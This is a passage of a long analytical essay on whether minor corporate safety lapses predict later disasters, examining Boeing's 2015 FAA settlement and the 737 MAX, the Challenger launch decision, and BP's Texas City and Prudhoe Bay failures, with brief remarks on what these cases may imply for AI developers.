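# Corporate histories where small safety lapses preceded costly safety failures

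## The claim that small lapses foreshadow large failures

Investigators of large corporate failures often find smaller breaches of safety or compliance rules in the same company's past. Boeing is a well-known example. In December 2015 it agreed to pay $12 million to settle multiple cases with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA announcement in World Airline News' *Boeing’s statement on U.S. Federal Aviation Administration settlement* (2015), the two main cases concerned late paperwork for fuel-tank safety equipment and a slow response to misshapen fasteners from a supplier. The FAA did not allege that either had made an aircraft unsafe. About three years later, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, for a total of 346.

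Small lapses also preceded large failures at BP, the Californian utility PG&E, the drug maker Purdue Pharma, Volkswagen and Facebook, and some advocates of AI regulation see these histories as a warning about AI companies. In *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), the Center for AI Policy worried that approaching launch dates make shortcuts tempting and that "one-time shortcuts can become habitual". It did not assume that AI executives are indifferent to safety.

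### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from Boeing to AI developers needs five premises:

1. The company's lapse was on record, and looked minor, before the large failure.
2. The large failure turned on a decision that people made under cost pressure.
3. The lapse and the decision came from the same feature of the company, such as its management or its incentives.
4. Companies with lapses of this kind go on to fail more often than comparable companies without them.
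5. What holds for these companies holds for AI developers.

Regulators' files and accident inquiries can usually establish whether a company had an earlier lapse and whether money or time influenced the later decision. It is harder to show that the lapse and the failure had a common origin, since that requires evidence about how the company worked in between. No single company's history can show whether companies with lapses fail more often, because that depends on the base rate of failure across all comparable companies. The Boeing pair is striking because it combines an earlier lapse with a later decision influenced by money or time, but anyone who forecasts from it is assuming that companies with lapses fail more often.

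A small lapse could be a warning of a large failure even if the two have different causes. For example, managers might conclude from a small fine for the lapse that breaches are cheap, and that belief could lead to the later failure. But if companies with lapses fail no more often than other companies, lapses don't predict failures, even if everything else on the list is true.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for extending the argument to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They compare the 737 MAX with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, and identify four mechanisms: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, an organisational structure that keeps safety information from those who could act on it, and the erosion of independent oversight. They see all four in today's AI developers.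 They concede that their cases show how the mechanisms operate, "not how often they end in failure", so the cases neither strengthen nor weaken the fourth premise. They also note two differences between AI and the earlier cases. Engineers can inspect a worn seal, whereas the faults of an AI system are diffuse and hard to measure, and AI developers discuss their own risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They doubt that this awareness protects anyone while the organisational structure stays the same, though they admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

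### Lapse, costly failure, cost pressure and precursor

A lapse is a documented breach of a safety or compliance duty, or of a company's own stated commitment, that did little visible harm when it occurred. Boeing's handling of its fasteners breached both its duty and its commitments, since the company repeatedly gave the FAA deadlines for fixing the problem and then missed them, according to KSL's *FAA fines Boeing $12M for fuel tank, other violations*. A lapse can be dangerous even if it does little visible harm. *Boeing Was Just Hit With a $12 Million Fine* (Chew, 2015) notes that the late fuel-tank paperwork was part of a safety effort that followed the mid-air explosion of TWA Flight 800, which killed 230 people.

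A lapse is a borderline case for this claim if it was recorded only after the failure. The FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021) describes 759 Boeing 737s that carried sensors without the right approval, along with suspect wing parts on other aircraft. The penalty letters in the FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) date from December 2019 and January 2020, after both 737 MAX crashes, so someone judging Boeing in 2018 could not have counted these breaches.

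A costly failure is a later failure that caused large harm, where acting safely would have meant the company giving up substantial money, time or sales. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody on board died, but writers in Regulation (2024), the Cato Institute's magazine, think the incident and Boeing's other quality problems probably killed people by pushing travellers from planes into cars, which are much more dangerous per mile. Whether the incident qualifies as a costly failure depends on whether one counts those deaths.

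Cost pressure is a budget, schedule or revenue incentive acting on the people who made a safety decision. NASA is a doubtful case because it is a public agency with no shareholders. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, describes strict budget limits from the White House and Congress, and managers scrambling to keep to a launch schedule. These pressures are close enough to commercial pressure to make NASA a useful case, though nobody there stood to profit from a sale.

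A lapse that came before a costly failure is a precursor only if its presence made the failure more probable. It need not have caused the failure, since it may only be a symptom of whatever did. Boeing's fuel-tank paperwork, for example, had no physical connection with the flight-control software in the 737 MAX. The FAA (2021) later penalised Boeing for falling short of its 2015 promises, partly because some managers had not given compliance enough priority. The paperwork was a precursor if the same inattention shaped the design of the MAX, but not if the inattention was confined to the offices that handled filings.

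### Four explanations of the sequence

Criminologists have long faced the same puzzle with individual offenders, whose past offences correlate with their present ones. *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Nagin and Paternoster, 2000) distinguishes two processes that could produce the correlation. A stable trait such as poor self-control may cause every offence, in which case the first offence does not cause the next. Or the first offence may itself weaken restraints and strengthen the incentives to offend again.

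A company's small lapses and large failures may share a cause, much as a stable trait can lie behind both in a person. For example, a bonus scheme that rewards speed could produce late paperwork in one department and a dangerous design in another. Punishing or correcting the late paperwork would then leave the danger in place. Alternatively, the lapse itself may change the company in one of two well-known ways. People may come to accept the breach as normal, or they may learn from a mild penalty that the consequences of a breach are bearable.

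#### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) for the gradual acceptance of departures from a standard because nothing bad has yet happened. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

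Vaughan began by looking for misconduct, but the apparent rule violations she found turned out to be "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules", according to a passage in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. For example, members of the official inquiry heard the word "waiver" and thought managers were recklessly waiving requirements, when it referred to a formal NASA procedure.

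The drift happened while engineers were following procedure. The booster's design predicted no erosion of the O-rings, so any erosion violated the specification. After the first instance, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let flights continue. That decision set a precedent for treating further erosion as expected. When a shuttle came home safely with somewhat worse damage, the engineers added that damage to the range they considered acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this growing body of experience to an elastic waistband. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, hot gas eroded one O-ring and reached its backup. Engineers first saw this as a strong signal of danger, then played it down because the backup was undamaged and they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida. Testing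 the seals at low temperature remained a low priority.

Vaughan's later essay *System Effects* explains why the warnings had so little force. Some were mixed, because a flight with no damage would follow one with damage. Some looked weak because the circumstances seemed highly unusual, and others came so often that they became routine. Budgets and schedules left no room for a thorough study of a problem that the shuttle appeared to be surviving. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so they tended to approve what the engineers had already accepted. Vaughan calls this last obstacle structural secrecy, to distinguish it from individuals hiding bad news.

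The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same pattern in 2003, this time involving insulating foam rather than O-rings. The finding is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Vaughan wrote most of the relevant chapter of the board's report, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) records.

Vaughan's account also fits the argument about lapses less well than its popularity suggests. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), which introduces an essay by Johann Rehberger on companies that trust the output of language models too readily, describes deviance as "ignoring safety protocols", but NASA's engineers were following theirs. This kind of drift may leave no recorded breach, so a count of NASA's rule violations could have missed the O-ring problem. If Vaughan is right, a clean compliance record is less reassuring than it seems, and a bad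 one may be evidence of a different problem.

#### A lesson learned from light punishment

Companies may also repeat a breach because it is profitable. In *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), who cite Boeing, Purdue and Volkswagen among their examples, compare the profit from misconduct with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. Where the profit is larger, shareholders can treat the fine as a cost of doing business. In their mathematical model, even a higher fine may achieve little, because the company can change its manager's pay to restore the incentive to misbehave, for instance by giving the manager a larger stake in the company's shares. The model assumes that enforcement is too weak to deter misconduct, so it shows the effects of weak penalties but not how common they are.

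Managers learn from a first penalty only if it is lower than they had feared and they change their behaviour as a result. If misconduct was profitable before the first fine and remained so afterwards, they learned nothing from the fine. Weak enforcement is then a cause outside the company that the earlier and later misconduct share.

In *The Cost of Doing Business* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin report that repeat offenders among US public companies are much larger than other offenders and pay smaller fines relative to their assets and revenue. Light penalties may encourage repetition, but large companies may also reoffend because they have more sites and staff, and so more occasions to offend. Lund and Sarin say they cannot tell from their data which parts of the enforcement system are failing.

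#### Coincidence

A small lapse and a later disaster may be unrelated. Large companies in regulated industries commit many breaches, and after a disaster investigators search the files for them. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind*, a paper on patient safety, calls it a "seemingly universal truth" that early warning signals come to light after major accidents, but this is weaker evidence of a link than it sounds. If nine in ten large manufacturers had a lapse on record in any given decade, about nine in ten disasters would follow a lapse even if the two were unrelated.

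### Evidence that would tell them apart

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | The same managers, budget or incentive lie behind both events | The suspected cause had gone before the second event |
| Normalisation of deviance | A dated series of decisions, each accepting a little more of the hazard that later did the damage | The failure involved an unrelated hazard, or managers saw the danger and went ahead |
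| Light punishment | Managers weighed penalties against profits, and breaches increased after a mild penalty | The company made expensive changes after the penalty and kept to them |
| Coincidence | Comparable companies had as many lapses and did not fail | Failures concentrate among companies with lapses, even after allowing for size |

More than one row can apply to the same company. For example, a tight budget can cause the first breach and later discourage anyone from reopening the question.

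Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that under the US Clean Water Act an additional sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators direct it at infrequent violators. This is because regulators seldom have to carry out the threat against such violators, not because they respond to it more. Frequent violators therefore seem to respond to penalties too, which favours explanations based on incentives over those based on a company's fixed bad character. It is unclear how far this finding about routine discharges applies to rare disasters.

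Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to test AI developers before a disaster happens, by examining how they revise their published safety policies. If the revisions follow new safety findings, the developer is probably learning, but if they follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive, normalisation is the better explanation.

### Questions for each case

The US Justice Department tells prosecutors how to weigh a company's past misconduct when deciding whether to bring charges. The factors include how long ago the misconduct occurred, how similar it was, whether it involved the same personnel or root cause, and, in heavily regulated industries, how the company's record compares with those of similar companies. Prosecutors are to give most weight to recent criminal cases and to conduct under the same management, and less to civil or regulatory settlements more than five years older than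 the conduct in question. The list reflects official judgement about blame and was not designed to forecast disasters, but it covers much of the evidence needed to assess whether small lapses foreshadow large failures.

Five questions adapt it to this report, and Challenger illustrates three of them. What did people know at the time? Thiokol's engineers suspected the cold but had no test data, and one of the leaks in their own charts had occurred at 75°F. Who decided? Senior managers at Thiokol reversed the advice not to launch and did not seek their engineers' agreement. What would the safer choice have required? It would have required at least another delay to a launch that had already slipped several times. Some writers add that Thiokol's managers feared for a new booster contract.

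The process, if not necessarily the people, was certainly the same as in the earlier lapse, since the same kind of joint had been going through the same readiness reviews for years. There is also a fair amount of evidence against a link. NASA halted flights for defects it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, which is hard to reconcile with a general disregard for safety. The shuttle also came back with anomalies after every mission, and none of them had destroyed a shuttle before January 1986.

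## A shared management cause: Boeing before the 737 MAX

A small lapse and a later disaster share a cause if some feature of the company made both more likely. Preventing the lapse without changing that feature would have made the disaster less likely only if the lapse itself had led to the disaster.

A lapse that shares a cause with a later disaster is only a weak warning if companies without that cause often have lapses too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three manufacturers in ten put deliveries ahead of compliance. Of those, 90% have a lapse on record and 10% go on to a disaster. Of the rest, 60% have a lapse and 2% a disaster. Suppose also that within each group, a disaster is equally likely with or without a lapse. The chance of disaster is then 4.4% for a manufacturer picked at random and 5.1% for one with a lapse. Knowing about the lapse barely changes the estimate, even though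 putting deliveries first makes a disaster five times as likely in this example.

To show that a company's small lapse and its later failure shared a cause, one has to name the management feature responsible, find evidence of it on both occasions, and show that it affected the people who made the decisions. "Boeing's culture" is too vague because it could explain almost any lapse.

### The settlement of December 2015

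Boeing's settlement with the FAA closed 13 investigations, with case numbers running from 2010 to 2015. The most significant concerned equipment that makes fuel tanks less flammable. In July 2012 the FAA proposed a $13.6 million penalty because Boeing was late with the installation instructions, according to AIN's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement on Regulatory Compliance Issues* (2015). Airlines needed the instructions for their 747s and 757s, and Boeing delivered them more than 300 days late, according to a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the Sun Journal. The FAA had already announced one other case, which concerned the misshapen fasteners on 777s. Boeing failed to correct that problem over two years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boeing to pay $12M to settle U.S. jet-safety cases*.

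The remaining 11 matters attracted less attention. The Sun Journal report describes several. A mechanic at a Japanese supplier had worked for years on 777 cargo doors without the correct tool and falsely recorded that the work was right. Boeing said its suppliers later re-measured the doors and found nothing out of specification. Boeing's own workers left tools inside wings and repeatedly omitted the wires that stop bolts from working loose.

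The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) classed most of the cases as "apparent failures of corrective action", meaning that Boeing had promised to fix a problem and had not, or that the problem had come back. Boeing admitted no violation but paid $12 million immediately. It also agreed to consider compliance when evaluating managers, to audit suppliers, and to meet yearly targets for the quality and timeliness of its submissions to the FAA. It faced up to $24 million more if it broke its commitments during the five years from 1 January 2016.

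Boeing also promised in the settlement that the two heads of its delegated certification unit would no longer argue the company's side in disputes with the FAA over compliance. The FAA does not have enough staff to check every design itself, so it authorises this unit to do much of the checking under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The unit's authorised representatives are Boeing employees who are meant to act for the FAA.

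The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that no aircraft manufacturer had ever paid the FAA more in an enforcement case than Boeing did. Boeing (2015) said that most of the matters dated back years and that it had already made many of the improvements.

### How the MAX's software worked

By then Boeing had been working on the 737 MAX for about four years. The fullest account of the programme is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the 737. The 737, a 1960s design, sits so low that the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines further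 forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air at a steep angle. Engine thrust could then pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, when it should have resisted smoothly.

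Boeing's remedy was a piece of flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It worked like this:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. The MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on only one of them.
2. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots did not have to do anything to trigger it.
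3. If the pilots brought the nose back up and the reading was still high, MCAS could push it down again.
4. The pilots could stop this by flipping two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser, provided they recognised what was happening.

A sensor that wrongly reported a high angle could therefore send a healthy aircraft towards the ground. This happened on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. A third pilot, in the jump seat, worked out the problem and told the crew to use the switches. The captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log. The next day, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes. The House Transportation Committee based its account of these events largely on the Indonesian and Ethiopian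 accident reports. There were also faults outside Boeing. The FAA later revoked the certificate of the Florida firm that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, and the photographs that Lion Air's mechanic supplied as proof of the sensor's installation showed a different aircraft.

Boeing accepted a single sensor largely because it assumed, as federal guidance does, that a pilot would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. A false activation would then be manageable, and Boeing did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny. But in November 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing staff repeated that finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

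Some people at Boeing asked the right questions. On 17 December 2015, within days of the FAA settlement, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed but did not redo its failure analyses. When an engineer asked that June whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", except that a pilot might fight the system and end up badly out of trim. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff that he had not known at the time about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the 10-second test.

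Whether the design broke the rules is still disputed. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) states that relying on one sensor contradicted an FAA requirement. Earlier that year, the committee's senior Republicans responded to a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general. They said in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its certification process at the time, and that some of the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-examined. Both could be right, since the FAA could have followed its process and still accepted a bad assumption.

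### The simulator incentive and what Boeing left out

Airlines that already flew the 737 wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX cheaply. The FAA has five levels of training for such a switch, and Boeing made staying at Level B, which requires a computer course but no simulator training, a design objective. In a contract signed in December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

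Boeing could have survived that loss, since its gross profit in 2018 alone was nearly $20 billion. But it was also marketing the short course to its other customers. In July 2014 it announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator, two years before the FAA decided whether they would. In February 2015 its chief technical pilot wrote that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some airlines, because there were too few simulators.

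The House Transportation Committee found documents connecting this incentive to what Boeing disclosed. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system the 737 already had, and an authorised representative agreed. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS. Hours later the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA. That August the FAA provisionally accepted Level B.

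The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including its increased power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News reported from the same investigation that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the changes, but the agency's certification engineers did not. FAA officials concentrated instead on areas they thought riskier, such as the larger engines and the landing gear, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. Boeing never told the FAA about the 10-second test, and no rule required it to. Prosecutors nonetheless charged Boeing over its dealings with the FAA, under a deferred prosecution agreement that the Justice Department later determined the company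 had breached.

There is therefore good evidence that the simulator incentive affected disclosure. The evidence that it led to the single sensor is weaker, mainly a wrong assumption and questions that colleagues dismissed. The incentive did influence at least one other design choice in 2013, when managers rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have jeopardised the training goal.

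### Testing the shared cause

| Date | FAA enforcement | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Early investigations under way | Boeing chooses to re-engine the 737; Southwest contract |
| 2012 | FAA proposes the fuel-tank penalty | Test pilot needs more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS |
| 2013 | FAA announces the fastener case | Staff agree not to present MCAS as a new function |
| December 2015 | Boeing and the FAA sign the settlement | Authorised representative asks about the single sensor |
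| March 2016 | Third month of the agreement | Boeing strengthens MCAS and drops it from the manual |
| March 2017 | Second year of the agreement | FAA certifies the MAX |

The lapses and the MAX decisions overlapped, as one would expect if a lasting feature of the company caused both. The dates also count against the idea that a light penalty taught Boeing to take risks, because staff settled how to describe MCAS two and a half years before the company paid its $12 million. The penalty could have influenced the decisions of March 2016, but there is no sign that anyone on the MAX programme had it in mind.

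The best candidate for the shared cause is the conflict of interest in delegated certification. According to the House Transportation Committee, the investigations behind the 2015 settlement found Boeing employees representing the company when they should have been representing the FAA. On the MAX, the committee documented four instances of authorised representatives failing to represent the FAA's interests, including the agreement to play down MCAS. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The problem continued after the crashes. In the FAA's *Settlement Agreement*, signed in February 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million over two cases that included alleged interference with the representatives' unit. After re-examining the evidence, the FAA dropped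 an allegation that Boeing had retaliated against a manager who reported pressure.

The same unit had the same conflict of interest before 2015 and throughout the MAX's certification. But aviation regulators around the world delegate work to manufacturers, and the committee examined only Boeing's unit. Without a survey from Airbus or another manufacturer, we can't tell whether 39% is unusual. The representatives also did part of their job by raising the sensor problem with colleagues, and some failures to tell the FAA broke no rule.

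Another possible shared cause is that managers gave compliance too little priority. In February 2021 the FAA imposed $5.4 million of the $24 million in deferred penalties because Boeing had missed some of its improvement targets and some managers had not given compliance enough priority. The finding is relevant because it covers an agreement that was in force while the FAA was certifying the MAX, but the FAA did not identify the managers or connect them with the MAX. Boeing had kept some of its promises. It improved some of its mechanics' specifications, which the FAA had said could be confusing, and it audited a sample of suppliers and found that the improper acceptance of parts was not typical, according to a person quoted in the Sun Journal report.

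Schedule and cost pressure is the most common explanation, and there is plenty of evidence for it on the MAX. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options after the first flight for keeping to the schedule. There is much less evidence of such pressure in the earlier lapses. The Sun Journal report leaves open whether workers omitted the lock wires because of poor training, sloppiness or a rush to meet deadlines. Managers may have neglected instructions for old 747s because they brought in no money, and hurried the MAX because it did. That would be a shared cause, but the explanation for the 747s is still a guess.

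There are also reasons to doubt any close connection. The fuel-tank case involved support for older aircraft, and the fastener case involved suppliers to the 777. Flight-control engineers and technical pilots on another programme handled MCAS. Boeing's managers did not always put deliveries first. In May 2017, just before the first delivery, they halted MAX flights because of possible defects in engine parts. Boeing also eventually fixed a badly designed switch that had led a test pilot to shut down an engine accidentally in March 2016, though some senior officials were reluctant.

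The Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) concluded that oversight problems from the same period were not specific to the MAX but "may have impacted" its certification. That seems about right. A shared cause probably explains Boeing's poor disclosure to the FAA, since the same unit and the same conflict of interest were involved both times. No one has shown that it also explains the decision to rely on one sensor.

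A lesser-known MAX defect most closely matches the 2015 cases. The aircraft was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing realised that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which left more than 80% of the fleet without it. Boeing planned to fix the software in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the Lion Air crash. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert necessary for safety. But as with the fasteners, the company knew of a fault and put off correcting it, and someone who had studied the settlement could have predicted behaviour like this.

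### What an observer could have known in 2016

Outsiders had little information in 2016. The FAA had announced a large penalty but said that it alleged no unsafe condition, and Boeing had said that the problems were old. The Seattle Times did not report many of the underlying cases until 2017, and the survey of authorised representatives was internal. An outsider could fairly have concluded from the settlement that Boeing was slow to correct known faults and to report to its regulator. That was a reason to check Boeing's next submissions carefully, but it did not indicate that the danger lay in the MAX's flight controls.

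The FAA was better placed because it had the case files and knew enough about the conflict of interest in the delegated unit to include a promise about it in the settlement. It could have done more of the MAX's certification itself. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the FAA delegated too much.

A federal report on Boeing's 787 gave a more specific public warning about the company's next design than the settlement over late paperwork did. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after lithium batteries caught fire on two aircraft. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA's reviewers had missed the gap. The 737 MAX was a different aircraft with a different fault, but with MCAS Boeing again underestimated what a single failure could do, and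 the FAA again did not catch it.

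## Spending cuts that weaken maintenance: BP from Texas City to Deepwater Horizon

A company defers maintenance when it puts off an inspection, repair or replacement that its equipment needs. Deferral counts as a lapse if the law or the company's own rules required the work. The company saves money immediately, but the danger builds slowly inside a pipe or behind a faulty gauge, where few people can see it. By the time the equipment fails, the manager who saved the money may have moved to another job.

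Unlike Boeing's late paperwork, deferred maintenance can directly cause a later failure at the same site. A pipe that nobody cleans, for example, may corrode until it leaks. Between 2005 and 2010, BP had disasters at a refinery in Texas, on pipelines in Alaska and at a well in the Gulf of Mexico. A faulty gauge at the refinery could not have caused the well to blow out, so any connection between the three disasters must involve BP's management and budgets.

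### Texas City

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, spent two years investigating the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. On 23 March 2005, workers were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the relief valves. The liquid then ran into a disposal drum whose stack vented straight into the air. It shot out of the stack like a geyser and evaporated, and the vapour exploded, probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the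 drum, and injured another 180 people.

Deferred maintenance was part of the cause. Managers knew before the restart that the tower's level gauge, a sight glass and a pressure valve were faulty, but nobody repaired them. The disposal system was a 1950s design. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting it to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but BP chose a cheaper option. The system's stack had already released flammable material eight times, and the refinery had investigated only two of the releases as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the restarts over the previous five years, the liquid had risen beyond the range of the gauge without causing an accident, which looks like normalisation of deviance.

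The neglect of the Texas City refinery began under Amoco, which owned it until merging with BP in 1999. Capital spending there fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000. After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to cut their cash costs by at least 25%, and Texas City came close to that target. The head of another BP refinery thought a cut of that size was unsafe and refused to carry it out in full. In 2002 an internal review linked the poor state of the Texas City equipment to a decade of reduced maintenance.

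In March 2004 a furnace pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining the piping, but nobody did. Workers had found thinning metal near the end of a maintenance shutdown but restarted the unit without repairing it. BP's investigators described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". Later that year BP's refining executives asked for another 25% spending cut, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it.

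This is strong evidence of cost pressure, but Texas City's maintenance spending did rise by 33% in 2003 and 2004. Much of the increase went on breakdowns. An industry benchmark also indicated that the refinery was spending more on maintenance than others of similar size and complexity, and managers used the comparison to justify a target for cutting that spending. A refinery with badly neglected equipment can cost more to maintain than a sound one, so an outsider comparing budgets might have wrongly concluded that Texas City was looking after its equipment unusually well.

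### Why good injury figures misled BP

Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material, while personal safety means preventing accidents to individual workers, such as slips and falls. Companies usually track personal safety by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers each year. BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury. Explosions are too rare to affect this rate in most years, and the habits that prevent falls don't stop a corroded pipe from failing.

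At Texas City, the reported injury rate improved while process safety got worse. In July 2004, two months after a contractor had fallen to his death, managers reported the refinery's best injury rate ever. Two more workers died that September. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 95% of its process-safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible linked the decline to BP's decision to drop the measure from its bonus formula. At that time, cost targets determined half of the bonus and safety a tenth, measured only by the injury rate.

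BP had ample warning before the March 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned consultants to survey 1,080 employees. The consultants found that managers watched personal safety closely because it counted during their own time in the job, whereas the results of neglecting equipment might come "on someone else's watch". BP's refining executives considered intervening but did not, because injury rates had improved. On 15 March, eight days before the explosion, the refinery's safety plan listed the risk that someone would be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months.

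On the Chemical Safety Board's advice, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel found serious process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. But the panel added in *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) that it was "under no illusion" that such weaknesses were limited to BP. If other companies shared them, these weaknesses were a poorer predictor of an explosion than Texas City alone suggests, although BP's refineries drew far more of the gravest safety citations than other companies' refineries.

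Minor injuries are also small failures, but at Texas City they became rarer as the danger of an explosion grew. Forecasting disasters from small failures requires choosing failures that involve the same hazard as the disaster, such as leaks. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) describes an industry standard for doing this, which the American Petroleum Institute first published in 2010.

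### Prudhoe Bay

BP also ran the Prudhoe Bay oil field in northern Alaska, which it owned jointly with ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and others. Transit lines carried the processed oil the last few miles to the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. As the field aged, less oil flowed through these lines, and it moved slowly enough for sediment to settle. According to the Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes* (2007), investigators found about six inches of sediment in a section of the 34-inch pipe that leaked. Bacteria can thrive in such sediment, which shields them from the flowing oil and the chemicals that protect the steel. They produce acid that eats pits, and eventually holes, in the pipe.

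Pipeline operators clean and inspect their lines with devices called pigs. A cleaning pig scrapes out sediment and water, and a "smart" pig measures the condition of the pipe wall. The company that runs the Trans-Alaska Pipeline cleaned it every 14 days. Members of Congress set out BP's pigging record in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *BP's Pipeline Spills at Prudhoe Bay* (2006). BP had last run a smart pig through the western transit line in 1998, and had found six areas of internal corrosion at the place that later leaked. Nobody had run a pig of any kind through the eastern line since 1992, when ARCO still operated it.

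BP relied instead on ultrasonic measurements at selected points. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Malone (2006), the head of BP America, explained why these measurements had missed the damage. The pits were the size of a dime and lay five to ten feet apart, and one inspection point a few feet from a pit had shown no corrosion. In 2005 BP noticed more corrosion in nearby equipment and planned to run a smart pig through the western line in mid-2006.

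The line leaked before then. An employee found the oil on 2 March 2006, about five days after the leak began. The leak-detection system had reportedly sounded four alarms in the preceding week, but operators took them to be false. The spill was the largest ever on Alaska's North Slope. The US Environmental Protection Agency puts the total for the spills covered by a later settlement at 212,252 gallons, nearly all of it from March.

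The US Department of Transportation then ordered BP to run smart pigs through the lines. In August the results for the eastern line showed 16 anomalies, and BP's technicians investigated and found a second, much smaller leak. BP announced that it would shut down the whole field but ended up keeping much of the western side running, at about half the field's normal output.

#### How much of this was about money?

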